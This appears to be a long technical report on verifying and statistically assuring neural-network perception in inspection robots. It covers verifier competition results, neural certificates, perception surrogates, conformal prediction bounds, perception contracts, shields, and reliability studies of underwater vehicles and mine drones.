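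Properties that turned out to be false also count as "solved", and they make up 1,182 of the 3,164 that the winner solved. The table gives the winner's results on some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Rewording keeps the label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | Advice suits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
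| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | Tiny camera movement keeps the label | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photo classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Pixel changes keep the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
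| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Other problem sets test whether an output stays within a given range, or changes in the right direction when an input changes. One uses a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings, a task close to inspection. Seven tools solved all 62 of its problems. Another set uses a simplified object detector, which must still locate the object with at least one of its bounding boxes after the pixels change. The winning tool proved this property in 66 of the 72 problems.

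The properties are often much weaker than they sound. For the indoor recognition networks, Ladner and colleagues give the examples of a 0.01 mm camera shift and a 0.00025 degree turn. A wheeled robot's camera shakes far more than that when the robot crosses a joint in the floor. The vision transformer problems let each colour value change by one step on a scale of 0 to 255, but a failing lamp can change every value by dozens of steps.

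Larger changes to an image are harder to withstand. Researchers trained one network specifically to make such proofs possible on small photographs, with changes of up to 2 steps in 255 to pixel values. It labelled 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove for 66% that the label was correct and would not change. When the researchers trained the same design for changes of up to 8 steps, it labelled only 57% correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35%. An engineer who wants a provable network may have to accept one that makes more mistakes.

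### Who checks the verifier

Verifiers have bugs too. The organisers counted at least one wrong answer from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. Agate, a newcomer, gave 955 wrong answers, most of them with invalid counterexamples that its developer traced to a last-minute bug. Invalid counterexamples are easy to catch, because anyone can run the network on them.

A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, because it passes as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the overall winner reported 123. That set excluded most problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Its perfect score may be a real advance, but a safety case couldn't rely on it.

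Two sets in the competition address this. One encodes logic puzzles whose answers the designer knows in advance, and the other contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from the usual search methods. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Until then, running two independently written verifiers on the same safety property seems a sensible precaution.

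### Why the largest network was not the hardest

The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG16 but left 77 of the 200 vision transformer properties unresolved, even though VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the transformers. The designers had already simplified the transformers by using only two or three layers and a form of normalisation that is easier to verify.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of problems. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's neurons in the same on or off state. The transformer set, however, excludes every property that a basic method could prove. Tools also had about 20 minutes for each VGG16 problem and 100 seconds for each transformer problem.

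The rest comes from the kind of arithmetic each network uses. VGG16 multiplies values that depend on the image by fixed weights, and straight-line bounds are exact for that. A transformer uses attention, which weighs parts of the image against each other, so it multiplies two values that both depend on the image. If two such values can each range from 0 to 1, and both are 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the best straight-line bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5, and this slack grows through the layers.

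Two networks that give the same outputs can differ in how hard they are to verify. One competition set contains existing networks rewritten to give the same outputs with more neurons that can switch on and off, which makes the same property harder to prove. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible. The type of layers, the size of the input set and the number of neurons that can switch matter more.

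### Learned safety functions

A learned version of a barrier function, or any network that plays the same part in a safety model, is called a neural certificate. It takes the robot's state, such as distance and speed, and rates it as safe or unsafe. For the store robot, a verifier has to prove two things about every state in the working range:

- Each state that the certificate rates as safe obeys the actual rule, so the robot is at least 20 centimetres from the container.
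- From each such state, the controller's next action leads to another state that the certificate rates as safe.

Run-time enforcement also requires the second condition. It rules out states where the robot still satisfies the rule but can no longer stop in time, such as when it is 30 centimetres from the container and moving at 0.5 metres per second.

A certificate that rates every state as unsafe passes both tests, because it leaves nothing to check. The engineer therefore also has to show that the charging station and the patrol route lie in the region rated safe.

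To check the second condition, the verifier needs the controller and the robot's motion as well as the certificate. The competition's certificate problems combine all three into one network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, with two to six state variables. The three best tools on this set proved six of the 12 problems and found counterexamples for the other six, so half of these trained certificates were wrong somewhere.

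Another set concerns a flying robot and a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must keep falling as the robot settles. The winner and the runner-up each solved all 80 problems, proving 68 of them, and no other tool proved any. The problems model the flight dynamics with a small network trained to imitate the real equations, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the equations.

These results are encouraging for learned safety models because the networks are small and a proof covers the whole range of states, including ones that no test run would reach. But a certificate depends on measurements of distance and speed. If a camera network supplies the distance, that network must be verified too.

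### From a stable label to a safe robot

Suppose an underwater vehicle uses camera images and a neural network to estimate its distance from a pipe it is following. A verifier proves that no small pixel change alters the estimate by more than a centimetre. In murky water, the estimate might still be 1 metre when the pipe is 20 centimetres away, and the vehicle would steer into the pipe even though the estimate is stable. Another network might lose the pipe in one frame out of ten and fail the stability test, but never endanger the pipe, because the vehicle hardly moves in a tenth of a second.

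"No pixel change misleads the network" does not imply "the robot never hits the pipe", or vice versa. Whether the robot hits the pipe depends on a loop in which the robot's position determines the image, the network turns the image into an action, and the action changes the position. Verifying the loop means bounding every position the robot can reach over many rounds.

Reachability tools can already verify a controller that receives the position directly. If the controller receives camera images instead, the tools also need a model of how the image depends on the position, and no equation gives this. Researchers approximate it with a perception surrogate, a generative network that produces an image from the robot's state. Joining the surrogate to the controller gives a single network that takes a few state variables and returns an action, with the thousands of pixels as intermediate values.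 The competition includes a network built this way from an aircraft taxiing controller. It has four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 of its problems.

### How much variation the surrogate should have

The first surrogates were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A GAN takes random numbers along with the state, so it can generate different images for the same position. These numbers have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell whether a proof that covers all values between −0.01 and 0.01 also covers conditions such as dusk.

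Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the random numbers, so their surrogate generates exactly one image for each state. They trained it to match the real image most closely where the image affects the controller's action. On four simulated control tasks, its images were closer than a GAN's to those from the simulator's camera, and the calculated range for the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

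Their experiments also show how much the choice of bounds matters in a loop, where slack from each step carries into the next. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, interval bounds gave a range about 50 times as wide as linear bounds over 20 steps. With four state variables free to vary, interval bounds certified none of the starting states, however finely the researchers divided them. Linear bounds with the same simple division left 27% undecided, and a better way of choosing which variable to divide cut this to 8%. On a four-variable braking task, even the best method left 56% undecided. Most of the slack came from the images rather than the equations of motion.

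A proof under this approach covers only one image per position, so it does not apply if a shadow falls on the pipe or a lamp has dimmed since training.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores the variation in a form that an engineer can interpret. Its surrogate takes the state and a few physical quantities as inputs. For a braking car, the quantity is the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead. A proof then covers every sun height in that range, even if the height jumps from one frame to the next. Allowing such jumps is more cautious than necessary. For an inspection robot, the quantities might be lamp brightness or the cloudiness of the water.

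### The braking benchmark

In this benchmark, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle using a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second. The car starts up to 60 metres away, at speeds up to 30 metres per second. The researchers divide these starting states into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed, and ask for each cell whether the car stops in time from every state in it.

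Akinwande and colleagues simulate 5,000 random runs from each cell. If any run ends in a collision, they mark the whole cell unsafe. For the remaining cells, they calculate forwards from a set of states to a set of images, then to a set of brake commands and the next set of states. Where the result is too loose, they divide the cell. If the result is still too loose, they work backwards from the collision to find the states that could lead to it, and check that the car is never in one of them.

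| Surrogate | Method | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Of the 1,825 undecided colour cells, 1,822 had not yet been analysed, and finishing was estimated to take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. The backward step produced most of the proofs (3,774 of the greyscale ones and 4,216 of the colour ones).

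Although the benchmark is fully resolved, 35% of the greyscale cells are unsafe, mostly because the car physically cannot stop in time. Under full braking it decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. In about 32% of all starting states, the car is closer to the obstacle than its stopping distance, and no controller could prevent a collision. The useful result for a robot's designer is the map of cells, because a safety model can use it to keep the robot out of the unsafe ones.

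The greyscale proof is complete, but it is not the stronger result, because it concerns a car that sees a rather poor imitation of the road. On a similarity score where 1 means identical images, the greyscale GAN scored only 0.45 against frames that the researchers had set aside, while the colour world model scored 0.82. The GAN available for the colour version scored 0.49 and was so large that the verification problem did not fit in the memory of a high-end graphics processor. It has 3.9 million parameters, compared with the world model's 29,000.

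### How far the proof reaches

As with any verification model, these proofs apply to the real robot only to the extent that the surrogate is faithful, and neither study proves how faithful it is. Both compare the surrogate with images from a simulator, which itself only approximates a real camera. The proof for the colour car does not cover rain or a dirty windscreen, because the surrogate does not generate images of them. Akinwande and colleagues also do not claim that their bounds are sound against rounding errors.

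A margin can absorb some of the difference. Suppose a proof shows that the store robot, with a surrogate camera, always stops at least 30 centimetres from a container. If the real robot's path never differs from the surrogate's by more than 10 centimetres, the real robot will still stay at least 20 centimetres away, as its rule requires. The hard part is showing that the difference never exceeds that limit. Geng and colleagues measured the average difference between the two paths from 20 starting states. It was below 1% of the range of each variable on three tasks and about 4.5% on the braking task. They suggest a statistical bound on the difference as the next step, which would make the guarantee probabilistic rather than absolute.

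Image similarity is also a poor guide to whether the robot will behave the same way. When Geng and colleagues trained a surrogate on image quality alone, its images for one task were slightly better than those of their final version, but the error in the controller's actions was 13 times as large. Engineers who validate a surrogate should compare the robot's actions and paths before they compare the images.

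### A vehicle that follows pipes

The pipe-following underwater vehicle produced by DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme needs most of these methods at once. Farrell and colleagues describe it as a low-cost vehicle that has to avoid obstacles. It has no satellite positioning and limited communication, its sonar readings arrive slowly, and its designers can only partly model how currents push it.

Researchers verified the networks that label the parts of each sonar image, and aspects of the closed loop. They handled the uncertain surroundings with online reachability, in which software recalculates during the mission where the vehicle could end up. Suppose, for illustration, that the vehicle is 1 metre from the pipe, the current can push it at up to 0.3 metres per second, and a new sonar image arrives every 2 seconds. The vehicle could drift 0.6 metres between images, which would leave it 0.4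 metres from the pipe. If the current doubles, the possible drift is 1.2 metres, more than the distance to the pipe, so the vehicle has to back off before the next image arrives. A proof completed before the mission would have had to assume the worst current from the start, or it would not have held when that current occurred.

This recalculation needs estimates of the current and of the vehicle's own position, and both depend on sensors that cover only part of the scene. Farrell and colleagues still list environmental uncertainty and partial observability as the open problems for this vehicle, alongside the evidence its developers collected. Formal analysis of the sonar network did not remove these problems, and probably could not, because a pipe buried in sand does not appear in the image that the network labels.

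### Vision-language task models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so an operator could ask a robot to photograph any container that looks corroded and let the model choose where to go. These models have billions of parameters and use attention throughout. The largest transformer in the competition's vision set has only 76,000 parameters, and the overall winner left more than a third of that set's problems unsolved.

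The braking study gives a sense of what attention costs inside a loop. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the colour benchmark's original attention network with a convolutional one, the older type of image network that applies the same small filters across the picture. They then compared three distance estimators with a budget of 10 GPU-hours each:

| Distance estimator | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average error |
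|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original attention network | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate network was by far the hardest to verify. Akinwande and colleagues describe finding efficient bounds for attention as an open problem. A vision-language model is also at least hundreds of times larger than the network that was verified on ten cells.

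Verification also needs a formal statement of what to prove, which better bounds would not provide. It is easy to write down that a braking car must not reach the obstacle, but nobody has an equivalent formula for "chose a sensible container" or for the set of all sentences that mean the same as the operator's instruction. The competition works around this for sentence classifiers by verifying only part of the system. A large language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the small network that classifies those numbers, over a box of values that contains some known rewordings. The proof does not cover the language model or any rewording that the model places outside the box.

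For now, an engineer who wants a vision-language model in an inspection robot should keep it in the task model and prove the safety properties without it. The store robot could use such a model to pick its next inspection point and still stop by a fixed rule, or by a certificate over distance and speed that is small enough for the tools to handle well. This protects the containers from the robot, but it does not prevent the model from photographing the wrong rack or reporting a corroded container as sound. The engineer has to measure how often those mistakes happen.

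## Statistical guarantees for learned components

An engineer who cannot prove anything about a network can still run it on many examples with known answers, record the errors, and infer how large the next error is likely to be. This works for a network of any size because it needs only inputs and outputs. The result is a probability, and it holds only if the examples resemble the robot's actual work.

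### The 990th smallest error

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose the store robot uses a camera network to estimate its distance from the nearest container, and the operator accepts that one estimate in 100 may break the bound. The engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Collect 999 images that played no part in training, and measure the true distance for each. These are the calibration examples.
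2. Calculate the error of each estimate and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Consider a new image. Its error and the 999 old ones make 1,000. If nothing sets the new image apart, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.
4. The new error is therefore among the 990 smallest with probability 990/1,000, or 99%. In that case it is no larger than the 990th smallest calibration error.

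If the 990th smallest of 999 errors is 6 centimetres, the next estimate will be within 6 centimetres of the truth with a probability of at least 99%. In general, with N examples and an error allowance α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. A 1% allowance needs at least 99 examples, because with fewer, k is larger than N and there is no bound. An allowance of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999.

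These steps do not depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey of the method, recommends it for this reason as a lightweight alternative to model-based verification. However, step 3 assumes that the 1,000 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent samples from the same conditions satisfy this assumption, but a thousand consecutive frames from one patrol are almost copies of each other and so do not represent tomorrow's patrol.

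The 99% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so some sets give a bound that is too low. With 999 examples per set, the true share of estimates outside the bound is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of sets.

Averaging over scenes matters more, as it did for the miss rate under bright and dim lights. If 5% of the images show a dark corner where the bound fails 20% of the time, and the bound always holds elsewhere, the overall failure rate is still the guaranteed 1%.

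### From one image to a whole patrol

If a patrol uses 100 estimates and each has a 1% chance of breaking the bound, adding those chances gives a useless upper limit of 100% for the whole patrol. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will break the bound in 63% of patrols. If they are closely linked, the rate could be as low as about 1%, but the engineer cannot tell which case applies from the error rate for single images. The engineer could instead allow each step only a 0.01% chance, but would then need 9,999 examples for every step, and the bound would be the largest error among them.

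Treating a whole patrol as one example works better. The engineer records 999 patrols, notes the largest error on each, and uses the 990th smallest of these errors as the bound. With 99% probability, every error on the next patrol stays within that bound. Successive images can be correlated, because only the patrols have to be exchangeable. However, the worst spot on the route sets the bound for the entire route.

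*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by giving each region of the state space its own error bound, based on the largest error in each run there. The total allowed probability that a bound fails is divided among a handful of regions instead of every time step. A search algorithm chooses the region boundaries and each region's share of that probability. Reachability analysis then uses each region's bound as the worst-case error there.

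The test used a one-tenth-scale race car that takes a corner in 50 steps and a network that reads 21 laser distances. Of 4,000 generated runs, 1,000 were used to choose the regions, 1,000 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. Most of the error occurred near the corner, and the car came closest to the wall just after it, so a single average over the track would have hidden the errors that mattered most.

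With nine regions, the analysis showed that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the wall with at least 95% probability. The error bounds held on 97.5% of the test runs. An earlier method, whose bounds vary with time instead of place, gave just under 20 centimetres, so the gain is small. The calculation took 212 hours. Merging similar branches more aggressively cut this to 49 hours, but the guaranteed distance fell to 9 centimetres.

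A 95% guarantee is much weaker than the store's operator needs. A whole-patrol bound that fails at most once in 10,000 patrols requires at least 9,999 recorded patrols, which would take 27 years at one a day. Splitting the allowed failure rate equally among nine regions would require nine times as many. Conformal prediction is practical for allowed failure rates of around 1% to 5%, and the remaining protection has to come from other measures, such as a stop function that doesn't use the camera.

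### Confusion matrices in a Markov model

A confusion matrix, a table of true and estimated states, usually records the errors of a network that outputs a label instead of a distance. The aircraft taxiway study turned this kind of table into a Markov chain, a step that *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) had already described.

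*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses the same step to design the controller. Its method, DeepDECS, runs quick checks alongside the network and keeps a separate confusion matrix for each combination of check results. One check requires the network's confidence to be at least 80%. Another tests whether a small change to the input could alter the label.

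Their example is a robot that travels between waypoints, perhaps to inspect infrastructure, and may meet another moving machine. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course. With the confidence check alone, 49,000 test samples gave these counts:

| | Collision course, recognised | Collision course, missed | Clear, false alarm | Clear, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 2,302 | 180 | 1,266 | 25,095 |
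| Failed the check | 2,786 | 353 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

The network missed 7% of the collision courses among samples that passed and 11% among those that failed. Its false alarm rates differed much more, at 5% and 50% respectively.

A controller needs the probability that the robot is on a collision course when the network has answered "clear". This depends on how common collision courses are. They make up 11% of the test samples but 25% of encounters in the robot's Markov model. Using the 25% rate, the counts imply that the risk of a collision course is 1.8% after a "clear" that passed the check and 9.6% after one that failed. The controller could drive on in the first case, and wait and look again in the second. DeepDECS searches for waiting rules that keep the chance of a collision-free journey at 90% or more, and offers those with the best trade-offs between safety and travel time.

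An engineer who copies the paper's worked example should recalculate its probabilities. The example divides each count by the total for one check result (pass or fail), so the probabilities for a true collision course add up to two instead of one. The paper's formula divides each count by all 5,621 collision-course samples, which gives 41% recognised and passed, 3% missed and passed, 50% recognised and failed, and 6% missed and failed.

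DeepDECS assumes that the test samples represent the conditions of use. Like the taxiway chain, it relies on point estimates and treats each new observation as independent of the previous one.

### Perception contracts

An engineer can also calculate how large a perception error can be before the robot becomes unsafe. At full speed on a dry floor, the store robot needs 22.5 centimetres to stop, and it must stay 20 centimetres from the container, so it must begin stopping at least 42.5 centimetres away. If its threshold for stopping is an estimated distance of 50 centimetres, it can overestimate the distance by up to 7.5 centimetres without breaking the rule, and underestimates only cause needless stops.

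This is a simple perception contract, which lists the acceptable estimates for each true state. A contract has to meet two conditions:

- **Correctness:** if the controller acts on any listed estimate, the robot stays within a set of safe states.
- **Conformance:** the real network's estimate is always on the list, in every environment the contract covers.

Correctness involves only motion and control, so an engineer can often prove it without modelling images. Conformance concerns the network, and the evidence for it usually comes from data.

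*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses contracts while a vehicle is driving. The vehicle doesn't know its true state, so the method reverses the contract to find which states could have produced the current estimate. A Bayesian neural network, which gives a spread of answers instead of one, learned this reverse mapping from 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest of these possible states.

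The simulations covered one car following another on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three steering controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. Given the true positions, the car was safe in all of them. With camera networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. In the other 45, which had fog or rain, it hit the other car or left its lane. The correction made the car safe in 33 of those 45, and driving took only 2.8% longer on average.

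In the other 12, the set of possible states did not include the true one. The safety theorem assumes that the set always contains the true state, but on test data it did so only 91.2% of the time. The 33 rescues are therefore test results that the theorem does not guarantee. A conformal bound over whole drives would at least give a probability that the assumption holds.

The steering controller also made a large difference. In bad weather, the correction rescued all 15 scenarios with one controller, 12 with another, and six with the third. The camera networks and the correction were the same throughout, so an engineer cannot judge how safe a robot is from its measured perception error without also considering the particular controller.

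### Interval decision processes built from data

The tile models of Peper and colleagues are interval Markov decision processes, which contain choices as well as ranges of probability. The choices represent detail that the models omit, because a tile covers many positions and the robot's next tile can depend on where in the current one it started. The model checker always assumes the worst choice.

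The ranges are calculated from error counts. If a network never makes a certain error in 200 samples from a tile, a standard 95% confidence interval still allows an error rate of up to 1.8%. The result is a nested guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the robot succeeds on at least a calculated share of its missions. A safety case should report the confidence level and the share separately, because the first accounts for the risk that the sample was unrepresentative and the second for the risk that an individual mission fails.

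Confidence in the whole model falls as the number of tiles grows, just as it does with the number of time steps. The procedure that Peper and colleagues published divides the 5% allowance for error among the possible estimates in one tile, but not among the tiles. With 576 tiles, up to 29 could have a wrong range on average. To be 95% confident in the whole model, an engineer would have to divide the allowance among the tiles too, which widens every range and lowers the guaranteed success rate.

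### Shields that allow for uncertain perception

An ordinary shield blocks unsafe actions, but it needs the robot's true state as input. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) replaces the perception network's single estimate of that state with a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

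Their test case is a simulated robot that follows the centre line of a taxiway. The network sorts each camera image into one of 15 states, each combining one of five sideways positions with one of three headings. The researchers collected 5,500 images, used 15% of them for calibration, and tried probabilities of 95%, 99% and 99.5%.

A higher probability requires larger sets, which leave the robot fewer permitted actions. For instance, if the robot could be at either edge of the taxiway, the shield may have to block both turns. When no action is left, the robot is stuck. At 95%, the robot completed its run more often than with an ordinary shield that used only the network's best estimate. At higher probabilities, it left the taxiway less often but also completed fewer runs because it got stuck more often.

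Scarbro and colleagues also prove that if the shield only permits actions with a risk of at most λ, the chance of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At their strictest setting (λ = 10%), this limit is 96% for their longest runs, which have 30 steps. The proof also assumes perfect perception and a robot that never gets stuck, so it guarantees little about the taxiing robot's safety.

The calibration images came from a robot without a shield, but the shield changes where the robot goes and therefore what it sees. The authors acknowledge that the 95% guarantee does not follow for the shielded robot. They suggest calibrating, running the robot with its shield, collecting new images and calibrating again, but leave the study of this loop to future work.

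### The miss rate of a learned safety model

A learned safety model has the same difficulty, because the task model determines which dangerous situations the safety model encounters. Suppose a classifier has to warn the store robot when it gets too near a container. In a test on 1,000 images of dangerous approaches, the classifier misses two of the 950 in good light and ten of the 50 in dim light, so its overall miss rate is 1.2%.

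The planner rarely goes too near a container in good light. If four in five of its dangerous approaches happen in dim light, the classifier will miss about 16% of them. Even if every image in the test set is labeled correctly, the set has the wrong mix of lighting for this planner. A planner update can change the mix of lighting in dangerous approaches again, even if the classifier stays the same.

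Accuracy over all images is an even worse measure. If one image in 100 shows danger, a classifier that never gives a warning is right 99% of the time.

The engineer should therefore calibrate the alarm threshold on dangerous approaches that the actual task model produces. The engineer collects 999 of them, records the classifier's danger score for each, and sets the threshold at the lowest score. A new dangerous approach then scores below the threshold with a probability of at most one in 1,000, which is the operator's limit for the stop function.

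This guarantee is again an average over calibration sets, and there is about a 37% chance that the true miss rate exceeds one in 1,000. The single hardest approach also sets the threshold, so the robot may stop constantly for harmless objects. At one dangerous approach per ten patrols, collecting 999 would take another 27 years, so engineers have to stage or simulate most of them and justify treating them as exchangeable with real ones.

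### Dust, radiation, murky water and changed sites

Inspection sites are unusually good at breaking the statistical condition:

- Dust builds up on a lens, so this month's errors tend to be larger than last month's, and the order of the cases matters.
- Radiation speckles camera images, most of all near the strongest sources, where a mistake could be most serious.
- Water turns murky with the tide, or when the vehicle's own propellers stir up the seabed.
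- Once an operator rearranges the racks, the calibration images show a store that no longer exists.

A conformal bound remains valid when the data changes between training and calibration, although the network may become less accurate. In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a network to locate a car on a hill from sharp images, then blurred the images for both calibration and testing. The bounds still held on about 95% of test runs, as intended, because the calibration errors included the effect of the blur.

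The dangerous changes are those that occur after calibration. If dust spoils one image in 20 and every spoiled image breaks the bound, the failure rate rises from 1% to about 6%. Nobody knows how many images the dust will spoil, so the real failure rate can't be calculated in advance.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* addresses this by measuring each condition separately. This covers dust only if someone listed it as a condition and collected dusty images. The correction by Miao and colleagues has a similar limit because its training data came from 20 weather settings in a simulator.

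Another approach is to test the new site before relying on the old guarantee. Peper and colleagues collect fresh data and calculate, for each tile, the probability that the network's error rates still lie within the original ranges. The site's score is the median of these probabilities. Four batches from unchanged surroundings scored between 0.65 and 0.78, and ten batches with a biased sensor all scored zero.

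The bias in those ten batches was so strong that the agent's success rate fell from 100% to about 50% at best, which may explain why the separation looks so clean. The researchers left out milder shifts because they could not tell whether these were still within the original model, but an operator would need the test most for such shifts. The median can also hide a local change. If dust affects one aisle in ten, most tiles look the same and the score barely moves. Peper and colleagues chose the median because the lowest score would often come from a tile with too little data.

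Run-time monitors, or the shield itself, can also detect problems while the robot is operating. Scarbro and colleagues suggest treating a stuck state as an early warning that further autonomous driving is risky. This helps when the network's predictions are uncertain, but if the network misclassifies a dusty container as clear floor with high confidence, the prediction set is small and wrong, and there is no warning.

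All these experiments used blur, fog, rain or artificial noise, and none used dust, radiation or murky water. Until such data exists, an operator can limit the robot's permitted use to the calibrated conditions. An underwater vehicle could carry a separate turbidity sensor and stop relying on the bound for its camera as soon as the reading exceeds the highest level in the calibration runs.

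## Evidence from simulation, trials and operation

Engineers have to run the whole robot to learn how often it will make mistakes in service and what will happen when it does, because an error rate measured on stored images shows neither. They run it first in simulation, then in hardware trials and finally in operation. They can repeat a simulation thousands of times, but it contains only what its builders put in. Hardware trials include real friction, delays and dirt, but a team may manage only a hundred of them.

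### Weighting errors by how often they occur

A network's failure rate depends on which images it receives, as with the store robot's classifier in dim light. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, therefore weight a network's errors by how often each kind of image occurs. Their main case is a simulated vehicle that inspects underwater assets such as pipelines and wind-farm cables. The method has four steps:

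1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every image in a cell should show the same object.
2. Estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell, based on how densely the collected images lie around it.
3. Sample slightly altered images in each cell and count the share that the network mislabels.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its likelihood, and add up the results.

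The total is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input. It is the classifier's equivalent of a stop function's probability of failure on demand.

The worked example uses points on a square, divided into 62,500 cells, instead of images. The network misclassified 1.8% of the test points. The plain average of the cells' failure rates was 0.30%, and the weighted total was 0.49%. Weighting raised the figure because the errors lay near the border between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

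Both figures are oddly far below the test error, which is itself a fair estimate of the same probability if the test points represent real use. The most likely explanation is how the method treats cells that contain no collected data. It labels each of these cells by a vote among the network's own answers, so a network that is wrong throughout a cell gets a failure rate of zero there. On another artificial data set, with sparser data, the test error was almost ten times the estimate (8% against 0.83%).

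The confidence bound also needs checking. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate. Its formula gives about 0.88%, unless the values printed as variances are really standard deviations.

The researchers simulate a BlueROV2, a small commercial underwater robot, in a model of a laboratory wave tank. The robot follows waypoints, recognises six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage, and then docks. Each image has almost 200,000 values, which would give far too many cells, so another network first compresses it to eight numbers. The researchers estimate the likelihoods from these eight numbers and test a random sample of cells.

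Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate but also lowered the network's average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 92% to 85%. For the docking cage alone, precision fell from 91% to 71%. A single failure rate for all objects does not show that loss, which matters a great deal for a vehicle that has to dock. On a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs, the same training cut average precision from 99% to 80%, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large drop may make a robot less reliable.

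The method makes seven assumptions, most of which they discuss openly. Each could fail under water:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Images of different objects always differ by some minimum amount | Silt makes a barrel and a tank look almost identical |
| The collected images represent real use | The team collected them in a calm pool |
| Every image in a cell shows the same object | The estimate of the minimum difference is too large |
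| The network beats random guessing in every cell | It always mistakes a barrel seen from the end for a ball |
| All images within a cell are equally likely | The vehicle's lamp favours some variations |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | One poor data set affects them all |
| Most of the uncertainty comes from which cells were sampled | Too few images support the likelihoods |

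To connect the failure rate to the mission, the researchers drew a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident. In one branch, a misclassified asset leads to bad navigation and then to the loss of a safe distance. The researchers suggest basing the acceptable risk on the record of human divers and remote operators, but they expect data on both to be scarce and urge the industry to collect it. Their safety argument covers only classification. The vehicle's position estimates, the timing of its detections and its tracking of objects need separate evidence.

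### A mine drone that has to bring itself home

*Towards Probabilistic Causal Discovery, Inference & Explanations for Autonomous Drones* (2023) concerns drones that scan a mine before and after excavation. A pilot usually flies them remotely, but signal loss is a serious risk underground, so each drone needs software that can take over, fly it out of the hazardous area and land it. Wind from the ventilation system can push the drone off course, and salt dust affects its motors and sensors. The salt also shifts, so the drone may have to leave by a different route.

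The 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues summarises a safety study of this return-to-home function. The researchers analysed the hazards, derived safety requirements from them and studied how failures might depend on each other. They then ran tests in a laboratory and in Aloft, a simulator with a model of a mine. The report still lists stronger evidence for harsh underground conditions as an open problem. That evidence matters more here than for a robot that can brake, because this drone's fallback is a complete autonomous flight that starts after something has gone wrong.

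*SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) used the same simulator to test a survey flight systematically. The tests varied five conditions: whether the route turns a corner, whether an obstacle blocks it, whether a waypoint lies near a wall, whether the mine is lit, and whether a person is present. Each condition has two values, which gives 32 possible situations. The software picks situations at random, flies the drone through them, logs every breach of two safety requirements and reports the share of situations covered. In total darkness, the drone used its depth camera to get around a corner but then hit a bar.

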